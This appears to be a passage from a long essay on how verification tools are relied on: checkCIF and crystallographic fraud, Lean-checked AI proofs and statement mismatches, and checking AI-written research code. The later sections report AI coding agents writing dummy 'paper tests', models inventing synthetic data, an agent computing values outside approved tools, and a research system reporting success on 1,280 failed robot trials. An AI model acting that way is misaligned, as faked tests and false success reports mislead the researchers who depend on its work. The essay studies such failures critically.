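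The reviewers may have looked less carefully because the software had passed the structures. IUCr's *letter from the president* gives some support for this. It calls 2010 the year when "crystallography lost its scientific innocence" and recalls that people had considered the journals' thorough checking a protection against fraud. But the editors also say they had thought it almost inconceivable that anyone would submit a fake structure. Reviewers who trusted their colleagues this much might have missed the fakes even without any software. The case doesn't show whether trust in the software or trust in colleagues mattered more.

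Retraction Watch's *Crystal myth* reports 11 more retractions about a year later, and *Retraction of articles* (2012) withdrew further papers published from 2005 to 2009. Another method might have caught some of the first 70. *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations* tested whether calculated energies supported the published positions of the atoms. The calculations clearly indicated an error in 20 of the organic structures. Their authors could still have replied that they had only misplaced some hydrogen atoms, so somebody would have had to investigate further.

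David Bimler, who investigates research fraud, uncovered a later fraud without any crystallographic test. In 2022 he traced about 800 papers to a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of fake articles. The signs were recycled images, irrelevant citations and irregular methods sections, none of which checkCIF examines. Singh Chawla (2023) reports in *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* that the Cambridge Structural Database flagged 992 structures from these papers and had retracted 209 of them by April 2023.

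### Good fit, wrong chemistry

Honest authors can also publish a model that fits the data but describes a compound that doesn't exist. In *Pathological crystal structures*, Raymond and Girolami (2023) collected published examples and explained how a chemist could have recognised them.

One of their examples is a 2018 report of three compounds with the formula Ni₂[LnCl₆], where Ln stands for cerium, europium or gadolinium. The crystals actually contained nickel atoms, each surrounded by six ammonia molecules, with a mixture of chloride and nitrate between them. Every atom in the published model was assigned to the wrong element, yet the model for the gadolinium compound could still fit the data.

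| Position in the crystal | Published element (electrons) | Actual contents (electrons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of each unit | Gadolinium (64) | Nickel (28) | 2.3 |
| Six surrounding atoms | Chlorine (17) | Nitrogen (7) | 2.4 |
| Between the units | Nickel (28) | Equal mixture of chlorine and nitrogen (average 12) | 2.3 |

The atoms at all three positions in the published structure had too many electrons, each by a factor of about 2.35. Refinement uses an overall scale factor to relate the measured intensities to the calculated ones. Intensity depends on the square of the electron count, so a scale factor that was off by a factor of about 5.5 (2.35 squared) could hide all three errors.

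A chemist had several reasons to doubt the result. The bonds around the central atom were about 2.1 ångströms long, but bonds between these metals and chlorine are typically about 2.7, and should be even longer in the unusual form reported. Bonds between nickel and ammonia are 2.12 ångströms long. The crystals were purple, like other compounds of nickel with six ammonia molecules, and they lasted for long periods in air, which compounds of the reported kind rarely if ever do. An ordinary elemental analysis would have shown immediately that the formula was wrong. The journal published a retraction in 2019. The source of the ammonia is still unclear.

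Raymond and Girolami call checkCIF a great program but warn that a completely incorrect model can have a flawless report, and that a correct structure can have many ALERTs. They chose their examples for teaching, generally without giving the checkCIF reports, and some of the structures are older than the program. Their review therefore shows what kinds of error can survive validation, but not how often errors survive or how often correct structures get many ALERTs.

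In at least one of their cases, the tests did point to the problem. In 2007 *Acta Crystallographica Section C* published a "novel heterocyclic compound" that turned out to be borax, a common mineral. The paper misidentified boron as carbon and some of the oxygen as nitrogen. None of the ingredients contained boron, which may have leached out of a glass vessel. According to Spek, Hirshfeld ALERTs indicated that the elements were wrong, but the paper appeared anyway, and a co-editor later recognised the mineral. The nickel compounds show why a reviewer needs chemical knowledge as well as the software, but for the borax paper the reviewers only had to follow up a warning that the software could give them.

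### Trusting a clean report, and fearing an ALERT

Linden lists complacency among the reasons avoidable mistakes still reach journals, along with inexperience, ignored ALERTs and ALERTs that authors do not understand. The slides also describe "blind reliance" by authors, who assume that "if there is no alert, it must be OK", and by reviewers, who assume that any ALERT means there must be a problem.

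One of Linden's examples shows the first mistake. An author had left a hydrogen atom out of both the structure and the formula, so the two hydrogen counts agreed. checkCIF produced only a level G ALERT about the angles around a carbon atom, although the map had a clear unexplained peak. The author insisted that the structure was fine because there was no serious ALERT, which is an error of omission. That explanation makes the example unusually good evidence of over-reliance, but it is only one case.

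Following an ALERT can also be a mistake. Spek describes a small organic molecule whose crystal symmetry had been reported correctly. The software flagged a possible higher symmetry, which was plausible because the molecule is nearly a mirror image of itself. The structure could be refined with the higher symmetry, but the fit was worse, part of the molecule seemed to vibrate too strongly, and two angles of the cell would have differed by 0.3° from the required 90°. An author who changed the symmetry just to clear the ALERT would have committed an error of commission by replacing a correct structure with a wrong one.

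In *checkCIF validation ALERTS*, Spek (2020) treats ALERTs as prompts for an expert, stressing that they are not necessarily errors and may point to interesting features of a crystal. The program leaves referees and readers to judge whether a structure is good or bad. Several minor ALERTs can together indicate a serious problem. The thresholds are a compromise, since stricter ones would produce more false alarms and looser ones would miss weak signs of trouble.

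This is sensible advice, but it depends on experts, and journals adopted the program because experts were scarce. Spek quotes authors who write to ask what "space group incorrect" means. They can't weigh such an ALERT against the evidence, so they are likely to either obey it or explain it away.

Fanwick, in *Mythical compounds*, goes further than Linden and argues that validation has led people to assume that correct crystallography means correct chemistry. That may well be true, but the evidence is testimony from experienced editors and a collection of cases. None of these crystallographers measured how closely people examined structures with and without a checkCIF report, so their accounts cannot show whether people check less because of the program, or how much less.

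### Changes since the frauds

Spek describes newer tests that look for invented data. The usual refinement method treats atoms as spheres, so it leaves a little unexplained electron density on the bonds between them. checkCIF now reports structures that have none, because their data may be invented.

Checks on the reflections have also become more important. Linden gives an example in which the model in the CIF included a water molecule, but the authors had left it out of the refinement that produced their reflection file. The CIF gave the highest unexplained peak in the map as 0.36 electrons per cubic ångström, but checkCIF recalculated it from the reflections and got 10.08. The same comparison can expose authors who edit numbers in the CIF to hide a problem. IUCr's *checkCIF procedure* now describes validation without diffraction data as incomplete, and the service uses the latest version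 of SHELXL to recreate the reflection file from the deposited data.

The number of checkCIF tests grew from about 400 in 2009 to 572 in 2025, but some of their limits may be too loose. *A survey of crystallographic quality metrics from CIFs* (2025), by staff of the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, compared several of these limits with more than a million deposited files. The limit for the R factor seemed well placed. However, 80% of structures had goodness-of-fit values between 0.969 and 1.143, while checkCIF gives no ALERT for values from 0.8 to 2.0. The survey suggests that values outside that wider range, which now produce a level C ALERT, may deserve level A or B.

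Tighter limits would not have corrected the nickel compounds' formula. The survey notes that a chemically impossible structure could, in theory, have good values on every measure it examined, and assumes that peer review will ensure the model is reasonable. But many chemistry referees never see the crystallographic data, and those who do may assume that validation has already checked them. Fanwick hopes that crystallographers will use artificial intelligence and their large databases to build a program that checks the chemistry as well.

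## Checking mathematical proofs by machine

Mathematicians can have a computer check every logical step of a proof. The most popular program for this is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, which is a far stronger guarantee than a clean report from Statcheck or checkCIF. But Lean checks the theorem as written in the code, and someone still has to confirm that it matches the one in the paper.

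Mathematicians call a proof in this form a formal proof, and writing one used to take enormous effort. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of code. In 2026 AI made such work routine. Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own results.

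### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof. Every proof must pass through a small trusted component called the kernel, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of Lean's logic. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, it doesn't matter who found it or how, even if an unreliable AI model wrote it. Lean's developers fixed a bug in the kernel in summer 2026, as de Moura reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), and they recommend checking proofs with several independently written checkers.

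Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. It contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, and experts review what goes into it. An author can take the definition of a prime number or a derivative from Mathlib, but has to write any definition that the library lacks.

Lean's kernel checks the logic of a proof, but not whether the statement being proved means what its author thinks it means. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that a certificate from Lean shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. They therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes all of their proofs.

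### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example of a wrong statement on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version applies to all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*:

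`n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, which holds. Lean still compiles the statement, because a false statement can be well formed.

In this case the kernel would protect the author, since it would not accept any proof. A misstated theorem is more dangerous if it happens to be true. Suppose the author limits *a*, *b* and *c* to positive numbers but writes "for some *n* ≥ 3" instead of "for every *n* ≥ 3". This statement has a very short proof. If *a*³ + *b*³ is not equal to *c*³, then *n* = 3 works. If they are equal, *a* and *b* must both be smaller than *c*, so *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ is less than *c*(*a*³ + *b*³), which is *c*⁴, and *n* = 4 works. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and someone could then wrongly claim that Lean had checked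 Fermat's Last Theorem.

Definitions can go wrong in the same way. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity gives 4. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to find a definition that excluded the others. A person reading a formal definition has to look for such exceptions.

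### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard wants people to answer four questions before they say that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it, especially if an AI wrote the code.

1. **Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?** Someone who knows both Lean and the subject reads the statement, along with any definitions it uses that are not in Mathlib.
2. **Does the code compile?** Someone other than the author runs Lean on all of it.
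3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A program called Comparator compares the theorem that the code proves with a separate copy of the statement. This catches code that quietly redefines a term to make the theorem easier.
4. **Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in the kernel?** Other checkers go through the same proof.

Software can answer all of these questions except the first, but the other three are not trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company that he could not endorse the proof until the code had compiled, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

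*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns whole research papers into Lean projects. All the projects compiled with no gaps in their proofs, but the researchers still corrected the code by hand before releasing it.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. (Counts of the release vary: DeMillo and Lipton cite OpenAI as describing 162 of the papers as machine-verified.)

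One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper gives a proof for all cases, but the main theorem proved in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the conjecture itself still depends on the written argument. Buzzard considers even the Lean proof of the corollary an impressive achievement.

OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formal proofs were unfinished when the company decided to release everything. Readers may see a Lean file next to a paper and wrongly assume that it covers the main result, much as some people assumed that an unstamped headline had been checked.

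Other mismatches are smaller. One of OpenAI's papers requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made of points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out the requirement, as *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out and OpenAI acknowledges in its notes. Leaving out a requirement can make a theorem stronger or weaker. If the requirement is an assumption, the formal theorem is stronger because it covers more cases, and the paper's version follows from it. If the requirement is a property of an object that the paper claims exists, the formal theorem is weaker. *LeanReviewBench* counts both as misalignments, but only the second leaves part of the paper's claim unproved.

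OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with how Lean works, since its kernel would reject a step with a wrong sign, but it is weak evidence on its own. If OpenAI had withdrawn three papers at random, there would have been about a one in six chance that all three came from the 55% without code. The three papers also hardly count as separate cases, because the same error led to all three withdrawals.

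By 12 November, five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically checked many of the papers against the four questions. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail. But Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that the problems counted as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had any chance to examine the solutions. The early announcement did not affect the truth of results in papers whose code proves the main theorem, but it gave readers of the other papers a reason to stop checking.

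### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. No paper accompanied it because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

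The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. Mathlib already had a formal statement of this, only a few lines long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is ½.

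Even these few lines need careful reading. Because *n* starts at 0, the formula −2(*n* + 1) correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. If Lean's natural numbers started at 1, the list would begin at −4, and the zero at −2 would make the statement false. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one. Experts in Lean and number theory had gone through these details long before anyone had a proof.

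Most of the work on the remaining three questions took a single day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists when each check finished.

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Lean compiles all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel goes through every file again | No rejections |
| 19:05 | The independent checker nanoda examines the complete proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
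| 21:19 | The checker con-leche examines the complete proof and compares its theorems with separate copies of the statements | Accepted, and the statements match |
| About 21:55 | The checker lean4lean goes through every file | Accepted |

Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The second check matters because a single altered definition in Mathlib could have changed the meaning of the theorem.

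By the following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which goes through Buzzard's questions one by one. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof, and two of them have themselves been proved unable to accept a false theorem.

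Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model helped write the proof. Sutherland published the files and commands, and others got the same results on their own machines. The company's role in both the proof and the checks would be a concern if everyone had relied on Sutherland's report alone.

Older versions of two of the checkers could not process the proof because it used a kind of definition they didn't support. Both reported that they had not checked it, and Sutherland's log lists this separately from a rejection. By contrast, Statcheck's output omits results that the program cannot read.

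People read a few lines of Mathlib closely and nobody read the 17 million lines, which seems a sensible use of their time. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find in the proof.

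### Definitions that nobody has reviewed

The community could answer the first question quickly only because Mathlib already had every definition it needed. Mathlib lacks some of the definitions needed for many other theorems. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. Anyone who wanted to know what a proof of the conjecture had established would first have to read those lines or find someone who had.

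The classification of finite simple groups is a more extreme case. The theorem lists the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement uses Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of the library. About 5,600 of these contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

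Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the AI had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the kernel would not have accepted a proof. But if a wrong definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and provable, though weaker than mathematicians think. Only someone who reads the definitions, or tests them on known examples, would find that kind of error.

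Tools can reduce the amount of reading. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) shows authors each assumption of the formal theorem beside the sentence in their paper it comes from, and marks any assumption missing from the paper. Authors can therefore confirm the statement without reading the proof, and they are well placed to do so because they know what they meant. When the developers ran the system on one of their own papers, about neural causal models, it proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

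Other tools give the comparison to a language model. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a system that uses ordinary search to shortlist formal statements that might correspond to a result in a paper, then has a model judge whether one of them matches. Measuring how often such a model is wrong is difficult without reliable answers to compare its judgments with. *LeanReviewBench* provides 87 pairs labelled as aligned and 110 labelled as misaligned, but an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the initial labels and passed only the uncertain cases to a person. Another model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-6 Astra would get too high a score.

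### Whether the written proof has to match

A formal proof can be valid even when the written proof it is meant to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it.

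When an AI translates a written proof into a formal one for the proof checker Lean, it keeps revising the formal proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the final version proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it still follows the original argument. If that argument contains an error, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function and requires four additional derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, so it proves slightly less. A second bound differs in both its formula and its method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the main theorem is correct and do not claim that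 the written proof contains a mistake, but they argue that the Lean code doesn't rule one out.

Research also shows that translating every mathematical text faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that Martin Vechev's team at ETH Zurich audited work from OpenAI and Axiom, as well as 29 other AI-assisted proofs, and found many papers that did not agree with their code. In several cases, the code used a different method from the one described in the paper. The team built a system called HumanLean to produce formal proofs that are easier to read and compare with the paper. Human reviewers found no mismatches in nine papers that the team formalised. This is encouraging, but a sample of nine with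 no mismatches is statistically compatible with a mismatch rate as high as 28%.

De Moura told Cole that mistakes in the statement are serious, but that differences in the argument are less worrying if the theorem still holds. He also questions whether another AI tool is the right remedy. He is clearly right that differences in the argument don't affect the truth of the main theorem, because the kernel has checked one proof of it and a flaw in a second proof cannot make it false.

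Mathematicians use papers for more than their main theorems. Someone who builds on the lemma with four derivatives from the Navier–Stokes paper is relying on the written argument, because Lean has checked only the version with five. OpenAI describes its code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, so a reader could easily think it covers the lemmas too. It would help to list, for each numbered result, whether the code proves it as printed, proves a different version or leaves it out.

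### A proof that nobody understands

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, criticise it and use its ideas elsewhere. Their objection to machine-checked proofs applies even when the check works as intended. On this view, people can learn whether a proof that only a machine can read has been verified, but they can't understand it or apply its ideas to other problems.

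Their argument about understanding is stronger than their argument about reliability. They predict that mathematicians will have to keep revising the definitions behind any truly interesting theorem, so formal provers will always report failure. Two days after the date of their paper, Alpöge released a proof of one of the most interesting theorems, and it passed formal checking with a definition already in Mathlib.

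Knowing only whether a statement is true can also be very useful. Mathematicians have proved many results that begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or a more general version of it. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such results are valid whether or not the assumption is true, but people who want to use the conclusions need it to be true. For example, Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers is certain to give the right answer only if the generalised hypothesis is true for the functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and Alpöge's code proves that as well.

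Even so, few mathematicians would be content to leave the proof unread. The Lean and Mathlib communities end their certification of the proof by saying that they look forward to work explaining its new ideas. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Terence Tao warns that large numbers of undigested machine solutions may discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. Better checking would not prevent this, because people could be discouraged even when a problem is correctly marked as solved. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this an appeal to authority. He says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it himself.

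Nobody in this dispute has measured whether mathematicians read a paper less closely when it comes with Lean code. They probably do, and much of that would be reasonable. A referee who skips the details of a proof that the kernel has accepted is very unlikely to miss an error in the theorem. But skipping the formal statement would be complacent, since an expert may need only a few minutes to read it if Mathlib has the definitions. Vechev told Cole that there are too few experts to check many of the AI-generated proofs. The shortage would matter less if experts spent their time on the statements, the definitions, and the lemmas that other people want to use.

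## Checking research code written by AI

Lean can check a proof because somebody has written down exactly what it should establish. Scientists who write code to analyse their data rarely have such an exact specification, and if they knew the right answer in advance they wouldn't need the analysis. A program can therefore run without errors, pass its tests and still calculate the wrong quantity. Many scientists now ask AI models to write this code, so they have to look for such mistakes in programs they didn't write.

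### A merge that loses 40 patients

Suppose a researcher compares the blood pressure of 100 patients who took a drug with that of 100 controls, 60 from clinic A and 40 from clinic B. One file lists the patients and their groups, and another contains the measurements. The researcher asks an AI model to combine the files and calculate the difference between the groups.

The model uses the merge function in pandas, a Python library, which by default keeps only the patients whose ID appears in both files. Clinic B's patients have IDs like B-017 in one file and B017 in the other, so none of them match, and all 40 disappear without an error message.

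| Group | Patients before the merge | Patients after it | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Controls, clinic A | 60 | 60 | 142 |
| Controls, clinic B | 40 | 0 | 152 |

The mean of all 100 controls is 146, so the real difference between the groups is 6 mmHg. The program gives 2.

Most checks would miss this error. The merged table has no gaps, a plot of the two groups shows ordinary blood pressures, and a difference of 2 mmHg is believable. Someone who reads the code will see a normal merge command. A unit test, which runs a piece of code on a small input with a known answer, will pass if its made-up patients have matching IDs.

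Counting the unique patient IDs in each group after the merge reveals the problem. The researcher doesn't know the true effect of the drug, but does know that there should be 100 controls, and the table has 60. Counting all the rows together is less reliable. If 40 of the treated patients had been measured twice, the merged table would have 140 treated rows and 60 control rows, which add up to the expected 200.

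People make coding mistakes too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a bug in human-written code for a satellite that measures X-ray polarization. An indexing error dropped all the data from the third of the satellite's three detectors. A person eventually reported the error.

An AI system that runs a whole project may also overlook signs that a person would notice. *Agon* (2026), a paper on an autonomous research system, describes robotics experiments in which the robot never touched its target in 1,280 trials, although every trial ended with a report of normal completion. Videos showed the grippers closing on empty air, but the system accepted them as ordinary evidence.

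Asking the AI to write tests as well only partly solves the problem. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, warn of "paper tests", which pass without checking the real logic because a coding agent has inserted invented inputs or dummy functions. They advise researchers to specify the tests before asking for the code, and to test the result independently even when the model reports success.

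### What scientists say they do

In the summer of 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program (*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, 2025). The best predictor of how productive they felt with AI was the number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. They also tended to feel more productive if they had less programming experience, or made less use of testing, code review and version control. This suggests that some judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they have checked. However, the survey did not measure whether the code was correct.

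The questionnaire also asked AI users to describe one recent task and how they decided the output was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed the 527 answers, 506 of which were clear enough to classify. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned each method, and whether that method would reveal the missing controls in the example above.

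| Method | Share of accounts | Would it reveal the missing controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% | No |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% | Only if they looked at the group sizes |
| Read the code | 19.4% | Only if they knew that the IDs differed |
| Inspected a plot | 16.2% | Probably not |
| Compared with an earlier result | 7.5% | Yes, if it came from the same data |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% | Only if a test counted the real patients |
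| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% | Perhaps, if that person knew the study |

The example is not far-fetched. Data handling, which includes merging files, was the most common use of AI, at 23.9% of accounts.

Respondents also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. These ratings had no reliable relationship with the checking methods respondents reported, but were more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it. A scientist's confidence is therefore poor evidence of how thoroughly they checked the code.

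The low figure for automated tests may understate how many people use them. People were describing a single task from memory and may have left out checks they thought too obvious to mention. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the answer clearly referred to a set of tests. In another part of the survey, 28.7% of the same people said they regularly used unit tests. Some of them may have skipped unit tests for a small script, or used them without saying so.

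The survey also doesn't show that scientists check less because of AI. It didn't compare how they check AI-written code with how they check their own, and earlier studies had already found that testing in scientific software was often informal or absent. But relying on running the code as a check may have become riskier since 2025. Most respondents used ChatGPT, and only seven named the coding agent Claude Code as their main tool. Such an agent can run its own program and fix the errors before handing it over, so a researcher learns very little by running it again.

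### Watching people check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched people check code instead of asking them about it. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The researchers decided in advance that the agent's code would be correct in two tasks, have an obvious defect in two, and have a silent defect in two. The obvious defects made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment that explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

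Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced what happened in each one.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
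| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond the required checks. Far more came from people who checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a member's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Like counting the controls, this test requires someone to think of a fact that must be true if the code is right.

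Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in that second order, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Feedback seemed more useful. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They made additional checks about as often as before, but targeted them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

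Two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty, which is probably far more than participants would see at work and may have made them unusually suspicious. But one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The 39% success rate also depends heavily on the choice of defects, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Everyone used the agent, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more errors in code from another source.

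Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) found similar problems outside the laboratory. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, they surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14, possibly from the same group, at work with their own tools.

All but one of those surveyed had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Most programmers have at some time accepted a colleague's code with a bug in it, so the first figure is less alarming than it sounds. More usefully, developers who said they read the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs.

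### An astrophysics pipeline with layers of checks

If people overlook so much, adding more automated checks makes sense. Zhou's pipeline is a good example because its checks are unusually strict and Zhou measured how well they work. In it, a team of AI agents analyses X-ray observations, writes new analysis tools when needed and reports the results to a scientist.

The first safeguard is a rule about provenance, the record of where a number came from. An agent's report may contain a number only if one of these conditions holds:

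- a recorded output of an approved tool contains it;
- the scientist's request contains it;
- the report gives its location in a cited paper.

This makes it much harder for an agent to invent a result. Zhou cites an experiment by Yang, Liu and Xu in which AI models were given empty or insufficient data. The models produced synthetic data in 55.6% of runs even when they were free to report a failure, though they usually disclosed doing so. In one run of Zhou's pipeline, an agent calculated two missing values outside the approved tools, and the final report listed both as not measured.

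The rule guarantees where a number came from, but not that the number is right. The difference of 2 mmHg in the blood pressure example would satisfy it, because an approved tool produced that figure. The software also confirms only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so an agent could report the mean of the wrong group. It does not compare numbers from papers with the papers' text.

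A reproduction of published results shows why someone still has to look at the numbers together. The pipeline measured 14 quantities for Cygnus X-1, a black hole that orbits a star, and each agreed with the published value within three standard errors. But all ten measurements of polarization strength were below the published values. The pipeline's report noted this pattern without explaining it, and a companion paper traced it to how the analysis weighted the data.

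Under the second safeguard, each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by a language model from a different company than the model that wrote the tool. To test this process, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and submitted 69 changes without planted defects.

| Type of change | Submitted | Stopped by the automatic checks | Rejected by the reviewer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
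| With a planted defect | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Without one | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The automatic checks and the reviewer complement each other. Fifteen of the defects produced wrong results that the tools' own tests did not expose. The automatic checks passed all 15, but the reviewer rejected them all.

But the reviewer also rejected 58% of the changes without planted defects. At these rates, if one in ten of the changes it receives were defective, an accepted change would have only about a 0.6% chance of being defective, but only about one rejection in six would concern a defective change. Most of the objections to the other changes named real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so calling them false alarms is a little unfair. The eight models Zhou tried as the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes without planted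 defects. Zhou chose the model that caught the most defects, which also rejected the most changes without planted defects.

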